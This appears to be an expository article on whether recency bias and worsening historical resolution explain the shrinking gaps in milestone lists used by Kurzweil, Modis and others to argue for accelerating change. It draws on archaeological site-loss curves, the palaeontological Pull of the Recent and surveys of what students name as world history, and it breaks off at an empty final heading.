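# Recency bias and historical resolution in lists of milestones used to show accelerating change

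## Milestone lists and the charge of recency bias

A milestone list is a dated list of the events its compiler considers among the most important in a period, such as the history of computing, the history of humanity or everything since the big bang. Museums and teachers draw up such lists to give people a sense of proportion. Other writers treat them as data. Events on a typical list crowd together toward the present, and these writers conclude that change is accelerating. Critics reply that almost any list drawn up today would look crowded at its recent end, because compilers know more about recent events, care more about them and judge their importance too early. Here, recency bias means any tendency for recent events to take up more of a list than their true share, whatever the cause.

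Much of the argument concerns lists by three people. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, popularized the idea of accelerating change. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) charts milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer to support a forecast that technological change will soon become fast enough to transform human life irreversibly. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, supplied much of the data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he merged thirteen lists into one, but he forecast from it that the rate of change had peaked around 1990 and would now decline. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, found in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that the gaps between major historical events keep halving toward an "omega point" around 2040, where they would reach zero.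 He then asked whether the pattern only reflects how people remember the past.

### How gaps become a rate

In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) reprints Modis's merged list, with dates counted back from the year 2000. The table below shows six of the entries. Its last two columns are calculated from the dates by subtraction and division.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Milestones per 1,000 years |
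|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1,000,000,000 | 570,000,000 | 0.000002 |
| Invention of agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 0.16 |
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 3.2 |
| Steam engine, French and American revolutions | 225 | 125 | 8 |
| Modern physics, radio, automobile, airplane | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 22 |

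Kurzweil plots the number of years from each milestone to the next. On his own list, this gap falls from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Korotayev prefers to use the number of milestones per year, which is one divided by the gap in years. He finds that a very simple curve fits Modis's data almost perfectly, with the number of milestones per year equal to 2.054 divided by the number of years remaining until 2029. He takes the close fit as a sign that the acceleration is real.

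Modis also converts each gap into an amount of complexity. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds, multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds must be inversely proportional to the gap after it. With the dates in the table, this formula implies that the entry for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy added nearly 13 million times as much complexity as the first multicellular life did. That figure comes entirely from the dates and the assumption of equal importance, not from any measurement of complexity. Modis defends the assumption as a first approximation, on the ground that milestones at the very top of the scale must be roughly comparable. The result therefore depends heavily on which events the compiler included.

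### The charge

Modis's first list consisted of 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists by other people. He still had to supply most of the twentieth-century milestones himself, because only one of the other twelve lists covered that century.

The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) made the same complaint about Modis and Kurzweil in a more general form. Its author argued that someone living in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events for the preceding century as people today list for the twentieth. A compiler today reduces that earlier century to "the Reformation" but lists radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, the transistor, the Internet and the human genome for the twentieth.

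Spelled out, the charge runs as follows.

1. A reader of a milestone list can count how many events per century the compiler chose. The claim about acceleration concerns something else, the true rate: how many events per century would count as milestones if we knew every event and all its consequences.
2. Historical resolution, meaning how finely the surviving record lets us tell events apart and date them, gets worse with age. An old event is therefore less likely than an equally important recent one to have a date of its own in the record.
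3. From the events in the record, compilers pick recent ones more readily, because these have more salience: they come to mind faster and seem more important to people alive now.
4. Compilers have to rank recent events before anyone knows the consequences. Some of their recent entries will turn out to have little long-run significance, and later compilers will drop them.
5. Each of these tendencies makes a list denser toward the present even if the true rate never changes.
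6. So shrinking gaps on a milestone list do not, by themselves, establish that the true rate has risen.

The conclusion is hard to dispute, since few people would deny that old records are thinner or that people take a special interest in their own century. But the argument contains no quantities, so it would hold equally well whether recency bias added five per cent to the density of recent entries or multiplied it by a thousand.

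Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near* raises a different objection, which concerns the choice of graph axes. It argues that a chart with axes like Kurzweil's will show the pace of change shooting up to infinity "now", in whatever year someone draws it. This objection leaves open whether the events on the chart are a fair sample.

### An equation for the listed density

A small equation helps to keep the sources of bias apart:

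n(t) = λ(t)·r(t)·s(t) + f(t)

Here n(t) is the listed density at time t, in entries per century, and λ(t) is the true rate. r(t) is the chance that the record contains a deserving event with a date of its own, and s(t) is the chance that the compiler then picks it. The product r(t)s(t) is the capture probability, the chance that a deserving event is listed. f(t) is the rate of entries that do not deserve their place and will be dropped on later judgement.

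Modis's later work illustrates why the newest entries need separate treatment. In his update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, with twenty more years of data, he looked for the milestones that an exponential trend would have produced in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and saw none. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as the latest milestone and ranks its importance as comparable to that of the Internet. That ranking may be right or too modest, but a compiler in 2100 will have a much better basis for it. Early judgement can also miss milestones. If something that happened in 2010 will matter enormously and nobody has noticed yet, then s for recent years is lower than it looks, and the list makes the recent past seem emptier than it was.

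Now take two periods in which the true rate is the same, ten deserving events per century. The other numbers are invented too.

| Period | λ | r | s | f | n | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 100 years |
| Recent | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 10 | 10 years |

The listed density rises tenfold and the average gap shrinks from a century to a decade, although nothing has accelerated. None of the distortions has to be enormous to produce this result. Better records alone would multiply the density by 4.5, and the compiler's greater readiness to pick recent events adds a factor of 1.8. Because r and s multiply, together they raise the density from 1 to 8.1 entries per century. Fewer than two undeserving entries per century make up the rest.

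The acceleration may still be real. Suppose a reader has only the two listed densities, 1 and 10, but knows everything about the recent period. The reader also knows that the early s is 0.5 and the early f is zero, and is unsure only about the early r.

| Early r | Early λ | Recent λ | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 10 | doubled |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | unchanged |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | halved |

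The list is the same in every row and heavily biased toward the present in each. But if r was 0.4 in the early period, the true rate of change still doubled, and recency bias made the increase appear tenfold. Demonstrating a bias in r, s or f shows that n is a poor guide to λ, but it does not show that λ stayed constant.

### Exaggerated, created or undetermined

Critics often slide between three claims here, and each needs different evidence.

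The mildest version of the charge is that milestone lists exaggerate acceleration. This requires only that the combined effect of r, s and f favours recent events, and it is compatible with a good deal of real acceleration. *Special Present fallacy* begins by promising to explain "the whole data set" by the habits of list makers, but ends up roughly at this milder view. An earlier post on the same blog had argued that growth in world population could account for the acceleration of the last two thousand years, since more people make more breakthroughs. *Special Present fallacy* offers the hunch that population growth remained the major driver over that period, with some selection effects on top.

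That promise amounts to a much stronger claim, that recency bias creates all of the acceleration. The post supports it with a short derivation. A compiler who wants to cover a vast span of time and still include some recent events might naturally scatter them evenly along a logarithmic timeline, on which 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago are equally far apart. The ages of successive events then have a constant ratio. If each event is half as old as the one before, a milestone from 8,000 years ago is followed by one from 4,000 years ago, and one from 800 years ago is followed by one from 400 years ago. The gap is always the same fraction of the age, so the gaps shrink steadily toward the present whatever the true rate of change was. When the author fitted a straight line to Modis's gaps and ages, it accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation.

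This considerably weakens Korotayev's curve as evidence for a law of history, because a compiler's habit of spacing milestones could produce an equally good fit. If the gap is proportional to the age, then the rate, which is one divided by the gap, is proportional to one divided by the age. For any milestone older than a few centuries, the time from it to 2029 nearly equals its age, so his equation has exactly the form that even scattering would produce. The constant 2.054 corresponds to a compiler who places each milestone at about half the age of the previous one.

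Some compilers do seem to work this way. LePoire's *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* lists transitions at 15 billion, 5 billion, 1.5 billion and 500 million years ago and continues in the same manner to 50 years ago, with two entries for every power of ten. Modis noticed something related in the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year. In places Sagan seemed to be choosing events to fill each box of the calendar, rather than letting the spacing of the events determine what he included. These are only two of many lists, and an evenly spaced table might also be accurate.

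The equation gives a rough idea of how much capture probability would have to vary if bias alone created the apparent acceleration. The gap after the first multicellular life in Modis's list is about 11 million times as long as the fifty-year gap after 1900. If λ has been constant throughout the list, and f is ignored, the capture probability for that remote period would have to be 11 million times smaller than for the early twentieth century. Even if later compilers dropped nine in ten of the recent entries, the factor would still exceed a million. The required factor is about 120 after the invention of agriculture and only about six after the Renaissance entry. A sixfold difference over five centuries doesn't seem unreasonable. A factor of 11 million is harder to believe, but it doesn't refute the claim, because nobody has a scale for comparing the first sponges with the radio.

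Milestone data also do not show acceleration everywhere. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes development in the cosmos as slowing down for a few billion years after the big bang, which a simple preference for recent events would not produce. A critic might answer that cosmologists commonly measure time forward from the big bang, so events spread evenly on their logarithmic timeline would crowd together at the beginning. But that answer attributes the pattern to the starting point compilers choose for measuring time, and recency bias is only one case of this broader effect.

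Another possible view is that the lists are not evidence for or against acceleration, which leaves open whether change has sped up. The biologist PZ Myers, quoted in the blog post *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), came close to this view when he remarked that Kurzweil could have found similar taxonomic milestones in the ancestry of the cow. Schmidhuber's question about memory also fits best here, since he only raised the possibility that such lists "just reflect" how people store the past. Kurzweil answers that the trend does not depend on his own selection, because lists from many sources show it too. Schmidhuber objected that those sources are all contemporary and presumably share a similar bias.

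People who take this position argue that r, s and f in the equation are too poorly known, particularly for remote periods, for anyone to work back from n to λ. A usable estimate of the capture probability for old events, along with some idea of how many recent entries will last, would count against this position, but independent evidence of rapid change, such as population figures, would not.

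## Historical resolution and the thinning of older records

Archaeologists and palaeontologists have tried to measure how much historical resolution, or how finely a record separates and dates events, worsens with age. Their results give some idea of whether poor resolution could produce the shrinking gaps between milestones on these lists.

### Lost events, coarse dates and merged entries

Gaps between older milestones can look too long because evidence has perished, dates are imprecise, or a compiler has merged distinct events into one entry. Suppose 20 milestones occurred at even intervals over 100,000 years, one every 5,000 years. If only five left evidence that can be found today, the average gap appears to be 20,000 years.

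Coarse dates lengthen the average gap between milestones mainly when several events get the same date. Modis treats a milestone as a date, so events that share a date count as a single milestone. For example, 20 events spread over 100,000 years are about 5,000 years apart on average. If investigators can only assign them to five brackets of 20,000 years each, the list shrinks to five entries and the average gap grows to 20,000 years. Dating errors hardly change the average as long as each event keeps its own entry, because the list still has 20 events over the same period.

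A compiler with good evidence and dates may still list four separate advances as "stone tools". Grouping every four events this way would again reduce the 20 events to five entries.

The effects of lost events and coarse dates overlap, so correcting for each separately and multiplying the two corrections would overcorrect. If each event has a one-in-four chance of surviving, a bracket of four events has a 68 per cent chance of keeping at least one. About 3.4 of the five brackets then still have an entry, and the average gap is about 29,000 years. Multiplying the fourfold loss by the fourfold coarsening of dates would give 80,000 years.

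The thirteen lists that Modis merged show how imprecise dates for early events can be. Phillip Tobias, a South African palaeoanthropologist, put the acquisition of fire at 1.3 million years ago, while another list put it at 230,000 years ago. Part of that difference may come from different definitions of controlling fire.

The same lists also show how merging early events makes change appear to accelerate more. Between 2.8 and 1.2 million years ago, Tobias has ten entries, including the first stone tools, the first *Homo habilis* fossils and the spread of early humans out of Africa. Modis's own list, one of the thirteen, has only "first stone tools" for those years. The average gap in that period is about 180,000 years on Tobias's list, while on Modis's list 1.6 million years pass between stone tools and the next entry, speech. From about 100,000 years ago to the invention of writing, the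 two lists have similar average gaps, 26,000 years for Tobias and 32,000 for Modis. The gaps therefore shrink about sevenfold on Tobias's list and fiftyfold on Modis's. Tobias, a specialist in fossil humans, has his own reasons to cover the earlier period in detail, and his list stops at writing. Still, most of the difference in apparent acceleration comes from how finely the two compilers divided that earlier period.

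Poor resolution matters less when the aim is only to find a long-run trend. Shells and bones of very different ages often end up in the same layer, which palaeontologists call time-averaging. Terry and Novak (2015) point out that this mixing blurs information but also smooths out short-lived fluctuations, so researchers can detect a trend with less sampling. *Time-averaging and fidelity of modern death assemblages* adds that the loss of resolution is predictable. But a milestone list depends on counting separate events, which the mixing makes difficult.

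### How fast archaeological sites disappear

The best-known estimate of loss in archaeology comes from Todd Surovell, an archaeologist at the University of Wyoming, and colleagues (2009). They chose volcanic deposits because they could check the original numbers against another record. Eruptions leave material on land, where erosion gradually removes it, and a chemical trace in polar ice, which erosion on land does not affect. Contreras and Codding explain in *Landscape Taphonomy Predictably Complicates Demographic Reconstruction* that the team compared radiocarbon dates for volcanic deposits on land with the ice-core record. The difference between the two measured how much material of each age had disappeared.

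*Highly diverse Bronze Age population dynamics in Central-Southern Europe* gives the fitted curve as

n(t) = 5.726442 × 10⁶ × (t + 2176.4)^−1.3925309

where t is age in years and n(t) is the relative number of deposits of that age that survive. Only ratios between ages matter here. Bluhm and Surovell (2018), in *Validation of a global model of taphonomic bias using geologic radiocarbon ages*, later tested the result on deposits that were not volcanic. Their curve, which rests on more than 4,000 dates from the last 40,000 years, has the same form with different constants:

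n(t) = 8589.83 × (t + 1020.62)^−1.198

The table shows both curves applied to a population that builds exactly ten sites per century for 40,000 years, assuming that the curves hold up to the present.

| Age in years | Sites left per century, 2009 curve | Average gap | Sites left per century, 2018 curve | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 years | 10 | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 17 years | 4.4 | 23 years |
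| 5,000 | 1.9 | 53 years | 1.2 | 84 years |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 110 years | 0.58 | 170 years |
| 20,000 | 0.39 | 250 years | 0.27 | 370 years |
| 40,000 | 0.16 | 620 years | 0.12 | 840 years |

Taken at face value, the surviving sites would suggest that building had accelerated sixty- to eightyfold, even though its rate was constant. Beyond about 5,000 years, each doubling of age slightly more than doubles the gap between surviving sites, so loss of evidence can make a constant rate look something like Korotayev's curve, even if compilers don't favor recent events.

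The loss is too small to explain all of the apparent acceleration, however. Between the invention of agriculture, 11,000 years ago, and 1900, the 2009 curve gives a factor of about 12 and the 2018 curve a factor of about 18, but explaining the lists with a constant rate of milestones would require a factor of 120. Even if milestones disappeared as readily as sites do, something else would have to account for the remaining factor of seven to ten.

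In both curves, the rate of loss falls with age. On the 2009 curve, a new site has a 0.064 per cent chance of disappearing in a given year, and one that has lasted 10,000 years has a 0.011 per cent chance, presumably because the most exposed sites go first. At the initial rate, only about one site in 600 would last 10,000 years, compared with about one in eleven on the curve. The choice of formula therefore matters a great deal, and it is still unsettled. Brown, in *Everything is not yet lost*, refitted the volcanic data and found that a Weibull curve, another standard formula for survival times, fit better than either an exponential or a simplified version of the 2009 type.

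The survival of older sites also depends on where they are. Contreras and Codding argue that a global average can mislead badly in any particular landscape, because rivers bury or remove some surfaces and leave others alone. They simulated archaeological records using the ages of real landforms in the Coso Basin, in the western United States, and found that a correction based on those local ages recovered the past better than the global curve did. If a river has removed every surface in a valley older than 3,000 years, archaeologists will count zero older sites there, and multiplying that count by a correction factor can't recover the lost sites.

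Different materials also decay at different speeds. Surovell and Pelton, in *Spatio-temporal variation in the preservation of ancient faunal remains*, found that preservation differs between bone and sediment, and between arctic and other regions. *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (Surovell 2026) uses one curve for sediments and another for the remains of extinct animals in the contiguous United States. From 13,000 to 20,000 years ago, the sediment curve falls by a factor of 1.6 and the curve for animal remains by a factor of about 170.

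Some archaeologists leave their data uncorrected and use the curve as a benchmark. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*, for example, tests whether the dates differ from what a constant population would have left. In the Bronze Age study, which covers 1800 to 800 BC, the 2009 curve predicts only about 29 per cent more surviving material at the end of the period than at the beginning. The actual dates followed a very different pattern, and the researchers concluded that loss had not seriously distorted them. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* describes the correction as the best available, though "not universally accepted", and reports results with and without it.

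Archaeologists' choices can even leave recent periods underrepresented in the radiocarbon record. They have many other ways to date material from the last thousand years, so they send less of it for radiocarbon dating. In an illustrative simulation, Contreras and Codding halve the chance that such material enters the record.

Loss also makes new things appear to start late. In Surovell's 2026 simulation, 100 people reach a continent 13,500 years ago, grow in number by up to 1 per cent a year and hunt one species to extinction after 514 years. If 30 random sites and 30 random animal remains are then dated, the oldest site is typically 486 years younger than the arrival, because the first settlers were few and left little behind. The youngest animal remains are typically only 58 years older than the extinction. In more than half of the runs, the animals seem to die out before the hunters arrive.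 Dating 500 sites still leaves a typical error of 179 years for the arrival. An error of a few centuries hardly matters when milestones are 6,000 years apart, but it could reverse the order of two events that were close together.

### The Pull of the Recent

Palaeontologists have worried about a related distortion in counts of marine animals. The number of known genera (groups of closely related species) rises steeply through the Cenozoic, the last 66 million years. Compilers often record only the oldest and youngest known occurrences of a genus and assume that it existed the whole time between them. For a genus that is still alive, the youngest occurrence is today.

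The Pull of the Recent, an effect the palaeontologist David Raup defined in 1979, makes recent periods look richer in genera because biologists know today's animals far better than anyone knows those of earlier ages. If a genus has living members but its only known fossils are 30 million years old, the compiler counts it as present 20, 10 and 5 million years ago, although nobody has found fossils of those ages. If another genus lived until 2 million years ago but its last known fossil is also 30 million years old, the compiler counts it as extinct from 30 million years ago. Some later researchers attributed up to half of the Cenozoic increase in diversity to this effect.

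In 2003 five palaeontologists checked the effect for marine bivalves, the group that includes clams, oysters and scallops. They searched the literature for fossils from roughly the last five million years belonging to the 958 living genera and subgenera with a fossil record. Fossils that young trace a genus almost to the present without counting its living members. The researchers found them for 906 of the genera and subgenera. The ranges of the other 52, or 5.4 per cent, reached the present only because living members were counted, and removing those extensions hardly changed the rise in diversity.

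The standard database had implied a figure of about 47 per cent for the same group. Most of the difference arose because earlier palaeontologists had often placed fossils in broad genera, which specialists on living bivalves had since divided into narrower ones. Many genera that seemed to have no recent fossils had them listed under an older, broader name. Correcting the names reduced the missing share to 9 per cent, and adding genera whose fossils the database had overlooked reduced it to 5.4 per cent. The apparent gap in the fossil record came largely from merging categories, much as a list of milestones might record several different inventions as "stone tools".

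The team also checked whether fossils were easier to find in younger rocks. They examined 135 bivalve genera and subgenera known from both before and after the Maastrichtian, roughly the last six million years of the age of dinosaurs. About 13 per cent had no Maastrichtian fossils, compared with 11 per cent of sea urchins and their relatives, though that figure came from only 46 cases. The recent record is somewhat more complete, but the difference is far too small to explain the rise in bivalve diversity.

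Bivalves have hard shells and an unusually good fossil record, so the result may not hold for other animals. The test also did not remove other advantages of young deposits. For instance, small and delicate shells are easier to extract from loose sediment than from hard rock. Alroy (2007), in *The Pull of Lithification, Geography, and Collection Size*, reported a large Pull of the Recent for marine invertebrates in general, using the Paleobiology Database, a shared catalogue of fossil finds. *Dynamics of Origination and Extinction in the Marine Fossil Record* likewise treats the late rise in marine diversity as an artifact of heavier sampling combined with the Pull of the Recent. The palaeontologist Stanley, however, cites evidence that the counts for young periods are not greatly inflated. Still, the bivalve study shows that a plausible bias, which experts had thought might explain half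 of a trend, can turn out to be a tenth as large when someone checks the records.

### Why these corrections transfer poorly to milestones

Archaeologists count a dated site once, whether it is 500 or 20,000 years old, and the bivalve researchers could apply the same definition of each genus to fossils of every age. Compilers of milestone lists have no such rule for what counts as one milestone, so nobody can yet say how many are missing. "The invention of agriculture" covers the domestication of wheat, rice, maize, cattle and much else, on several continents and over thousands of years. A compiler who lists radio and television separately could reasonably divide agriculture into a dozen milestones, or keep it as one and merge radio and television.

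Surovell and colleagues could also compare their incomplete record with ice cores, and the bivalve researchers could compare theirs with living animals. A similar check on milestones would require a complete inventory of important events in at least one remote period, and none exists.

Even with an agreed definition, the loss rate for sites would be the wrong one to use, because a milestone usually leaves many traces and a historian needs only some of them. If each site has a 9 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, an innovation that left one site has a 9 per cent chance of being known from a site today. An innovation that left 50 sites has a 99 per cent chance, provided that the sites survive independently. Agriculture left far more than 50. The destruction of sites is therefore unlikely to hide an innovation that spread widely and left durable remains, but it can easily hide the earlier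 steps that led to it. An important idea, such as a new form of kinship or a way of settling disputes, may be lost however widely people adopted it if it left no durable objects.

The site curves also cover far too little time. Applying them to the first multicellular life, a billion years ago, gives a loss, relative to 1900, by a factor of about 74 million on the 2009 curve and 14 million on the 2018 curve. No conclusion should be drawn from how close the second figure is to the factor of 11 million that a constant rate of milestones would require. The calculation extends a curve fitted to 40,000 years of sediments 25,000 times further back, and applies it to an event that a single well-preserved fossil could reveal. The two curves differ fivefold at that distance, and an exponential with the same initial rate of loss would leave practically nothing.

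### Compilers who lump recent events

Poor resolution does not always favour the present, because compilers can merge recent events as well as old ones. The clearest case is Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, in which a day lasts about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. The dates Modis assigned to its 47 entries support his suspicion about the time slots. The last eleven entries, from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the present, are between 400 and 500 years apart, averaging 480. Sagan evidently found an event for each second. Periclean Athens and the Ch'in dynasty in China, which were about two centuries apart, share an entry because they fall in the same second.

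Something similar happens earlier in the calendar. Fourteen entries in a row, beginning with the Cambrian period about 570 million years ago, come one calendar day apart, or about 41 million years. Neither stretch shows any acceleration. Acceleration appears when Sagan moves from daily entries, through hours and minutes, to an entry every second, an interval 86,400 times shorter than a day. The calendar format thus creates a steep acceleration between the two stretches and hides any that took place within them.

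Sagan's calendar covers the modern age especially coarsely. Its final entry, 500 years after the one for the Renaissance, includes the widespread development of science and technology, a global culture, the means of human self-destruction, the first spacecraft and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Modis's own list has four entries after the Renaissance, spaced about 125 years apart on average: the industrial revolution, modern physics, DNA and the transistor together, and the Internet. A later version of the calendar by Druyan and Soter, in *Cosmic Calendar*, is less rigid and leaves several of the final seconds empty. But its last dated entry, one second before midnight, is for Copernicus, the voyages of discovery and the experimental method. It has no entries for the steam engine, electricity or the computer.

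Modis merges recent events too, though less drastically. The list of 14 milestones in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) has one entry for modern physics, electricity, the telephone, radio, the automobile and the airplane. The entry before it is the industrial revolution, 200 years before 2000, and the entry after it covers nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, 51 years before 2000. The two gaps between these three entries average 75 years. If electricity, the telephone, radio, the automobile and the airplane each had an entry, there would be six gaps averaging 25 years.

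This affects Modis's main conclusion, that the acceleration is ending. The last three gaps on the list are 46, 46 and 28 years, which Modis takes as a sign that the gaps are shrinking more slowly than before. But the final entry combines artificial intelligence, big data and social media. Giving each its own date after the Internet entry would divide the 28 years into three gaps averaging about nine, and most of the slowdown would disappear. A compiler who did this would also have to consider separating the wheel from writing, and cities from agriculture, which would make the older part of the list denser.

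## How living memory and viewpoint shape what counts as important

In 1526 an Ottoman army defeated the Hungarians at Mohács, and Hungary lost its independence for more than 400 years. Yet when psychologists asked Hungarian students for the most important events in world history, the ten most common answers included the failed Hungarian revolutions of 1848 and 1956 but not Mohács. Historians already know a great deal about the battle, so better records would not put it on the list. Mohács has low salience for these students, meaning that it doesn't readily come to mind or seem important to them, regardless of its consequences.

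In the equation for listed density, missing records lower r, while low salience lowers s, the chance that a compiler picks a recorded event. Archaeologists can raise r for a remote period by finding and dating new sites, but more evidence won't make a compiler more likely to list an event they already know about and consider minor.

### What students name as world history

For *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (2009), Liu, Paez and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,600 university students in 12 countries, including Hungary, between 2003 and 2006. Each student named the five people born in the last 1,000 years who they thought had the greatest impact on world history, good or bad. The students then imagined giving a seminar on world history and chose the seven most important events to teach.

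On average, 72 per cent of the events and 78 per cent of the people came from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For events, the share ranged from 62 per cent in Russia to 96 per cent in East Timor. The nineteenth century supplied another 7 per cent of the events and 9 per cent of the people. All earlier periods together supplied about a fifth of the events and an eighth of the people. The Second World War was the most common event in 10 of the 12 countries, and Hitler was the most common person in 8.

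In an earlier study, published in 2005, Liu's team used data from the 1990s on six Asian and six Western societies. More than two-thirds of the events and people in that study also came from the past 100 years. Liu and colleagues also cite Pennebaker and colleagues (2006) for the same preference for the recent past.

India and China have some of the longest written histories in the world, but the Indian students' ten most common events include nothing before the First World War, and the Chinese top ten has only three entries from before 1900: colonization, the Industrial Revolution and the Opium War. Poor records can therefore hardly be the main reason students preferred recent events. School lessons explain at most part of this preference. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the top ten in nine countries and the Iraq War in eight, although both were too recent to have reached most textbooks.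 Civil war and occupation had repeatedly interrupted the schooling of the East Timorese, who favoured recent events most of all.

Liu and colleagues think conversation and mass media matter more. They draw on Jan Assmann's idea that people share memories of events by word of mouth for 80 to 100 years, or three to four generations. A student might hear about an event within that window from a grandparent, but would have to learn about older ones from books, lessons and monuments. The window moves forward with time, so it is one way memory could produce the pattern that Schmidhuber suspected in lists of historical events. The Second World War is now leaving the window. If family memory kept it at the top, students should start to name it less often, although official commemoration may keep it there anyway.

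Heavy news coverage alone may not be enough to make people rank an event as important. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 received enormous attention worldwide, but it made the top ten only in India and Indonesia, which it struck directly. However, the researchers began collecting answers in October 2003, before the tsunami, which weakens this comparison.

Many students named very old events. Of the Turkish students, 35 per cent named the Ottoman conquest of Istanbul in 1453, and 33 per cent of the Russian students named the Christianization of Russia, which began in the tenth century. Both events are part of how the students' own nation came about. But most of the world's states are less than 200 years old, so people who care about the founding of their state will usually favour recent events even if they don't care about recency itself.

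An event can also stand out without changing many people's lives. Medical Xpress (2009) reported on a study of personal memories in which the American samples contained no references to the September 11 attacks. The researchers speculated that the attacks had a limited effect on how most Americans lived. They distinguished such "emotionally charged" events from "epoch-defining" ones, such as the siege of Sarajevo, which changed daily life for the people who went through it. Both kinds of event come to mind easily, but a milestone is supposed to have large consequences.

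For *Content analysis of living historical memory around the world*, Choi, Liu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 22,363 adults in 39 societies. They asked each person to name the three events that had most affected their country during the lifetimes of people they knew or had known. Terrorism dominated the answers in Western societies, while people in many developing societies named events connected with the founding of their nation. The answers show that contemporaries looking back over roughly the same period disagree about what mattered in it. They can't show how strongly people prefer recent events, because the question excluded older ones.

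### What share would be unbiased?

Seventy-eight per cent is a large share for one century out of ten, but that century also had far more people than the others. How much the students over-represented it depends on how many influential people it produced.

By a rough calculation, 41 per cent of the people born between 1000 and 2000 lived at least partly in the twentieth century. This assumes that world population averaged half a billion before 1900 and three billion afterwards. At 40 births a year per 1,000 people, about 18 billion people were born before 1900, of whom about 1.6 billion lived into the twentieth century. At 32 per 1,000, another 9.6 billion were born during that century. Birth rates before 1900 are uncertain, and if they were closer to 60 per 1,000, the share falls to 31 per cent.

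The table compares these shares with the students' choices. The last column shows how strongly the students favoured people from the last century, by dividing the actual odds of naming one by the expected odds. For example, an expected share of 10 per cent gives odds of 10 to 90, but the actual odds were 78 to 22, which is 32 times as high.

| Where influential people should fall | Expected share of the last century | Preference for the last century |
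|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers in every century | 10% | 32-fold |
| In proportion to people, higher early birth rate | 31% | 8-fold |
| In proportion to people, lower early birth rate | 41% | 5-fold |

A compiler with a 32-fold preference could easily produce the sixfold rise in capture probability that a constant rate since the Renaissance would require. But the figure of 32 is already based on assuming a constant rate. The lower figures are based on assuming that a larger population produces more influential people, which would be a real acceleration, though much smaller than the students' answers suggest.

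Neither assumption is clearly right. A twentieth-century leader could affect nearly every country at once, as the Second World War did, so the last century may deserve more entries than its share of the population would suggest. But someone who lived in 1450 has had far longer to influence later generations.

The students could go back as far as they liked when choosing events, so the 72 per cent for events needs a different comparison. A century is 2 per cent of the roughly 5,000 years since the first writing. The preference for recent events is therefore stronger than the preference for recent people, even though the percentage is lower.

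### The pull of one's own youth

A person's position in time also affects these judgements in ways other than recency. The New Republic reported on experiments by the psychologists Jonathan Koppel and Dorthe Berntsen, who asked 200 American adults to imagine an infant and estimate how old that person would be when the public event they considered the most important of their lifetime took place. About 80 per cent chose an age between 11 and 30. If such events were equally likely at any point in an 80-year life, 25 per cent would fall in those two decades.

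Koppel and Berntsen then made the question more objective by asking when the most important event would take place, rather than when the person would think it had. The answers were similar. Koppel suggested that people generalize from their private lives, in which marriage and the birth of children usually come in young adulthood. Because the participants were judging an imaginary life, the experiments measure what people expect of history and only indirectly how they would choose events for a list.

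The student surveys can't separate this youth effect from a preference for recent events. Liu's students averaged about 20 to 26 years old, depending on the country, so the years of their youth were also the most recent years. Liu and colleagues expected older adults to give more weight to the Cold War, which had been prominent when those adults were young.

For an older compiler, the two effects favor different periods. Kurzweil was 57 when *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005, and he was aged 11 to 30 from 1959 to 1978. If the youth effect influenced him, it would have made those years look fuller than the 1980s and 1990s, slightly weakening the apparent acceleration at the end of his chart. A shift of thirty years makes no visible difference to a trend that starts with the origin of life, but it could matter for Modis's claim that the rate of change peaked around 1990, which depends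 on the last few gaps.

### From students to compilers

The students' task was quite different from compiling a milestone list, so their 72 per cent is not an estimate of the bias in such lists. They had 20 to 25 minutes and worked from memory, whereas Kurzweil and Modis used encyclopedias, museum timelines and specialists' lists. Kurzweil and Modis also set out to cover billions of years, which forced them to include old events. Modis's merged list has only three entries in the hundred years before 2000.

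The subjects differ as well. War and other collective violence made up 48 per cent of the students' events, and other politics 27 per cent. The atomic bomb and the Industrial Revolution each made the top ten in six countries, and the Moon landing in three. Agriculture, writing and the printing press, all standard entries on milestone lists, did not make it in any country. Someone who thinks first of Hitler when asked about world history might still be able to compile a balanced history of technology.

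The order of the questions may have increased the difference. Liu and colleagues note that asking about people first could have reminded students of Hitler, and then of the Second World War when they were asked about events. They recommend repeating the survey with closed questions, in which respondents judge events that the researcher supplies. This would be closer to how compilers choose events from a reference work. Putting the same closed questions to historians of technology would give a much better estimate of s for compilers than any of the student surveys.

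One of the researchers' explanations does seem likely to apply to compilers. They suggest that people find it easier to treat wars and leaders as causes than slow processes such as economic growth or population change. Similarly, an invention with a name and a date, such as the telephone, is easier to list than cleaner water, better seed or cheaper steel, because these arrived in many small steps. If patents and newspapers have made it easier to attach a name and a date to recent inventions, compilers will tend to pick more of them.

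### Following the human line

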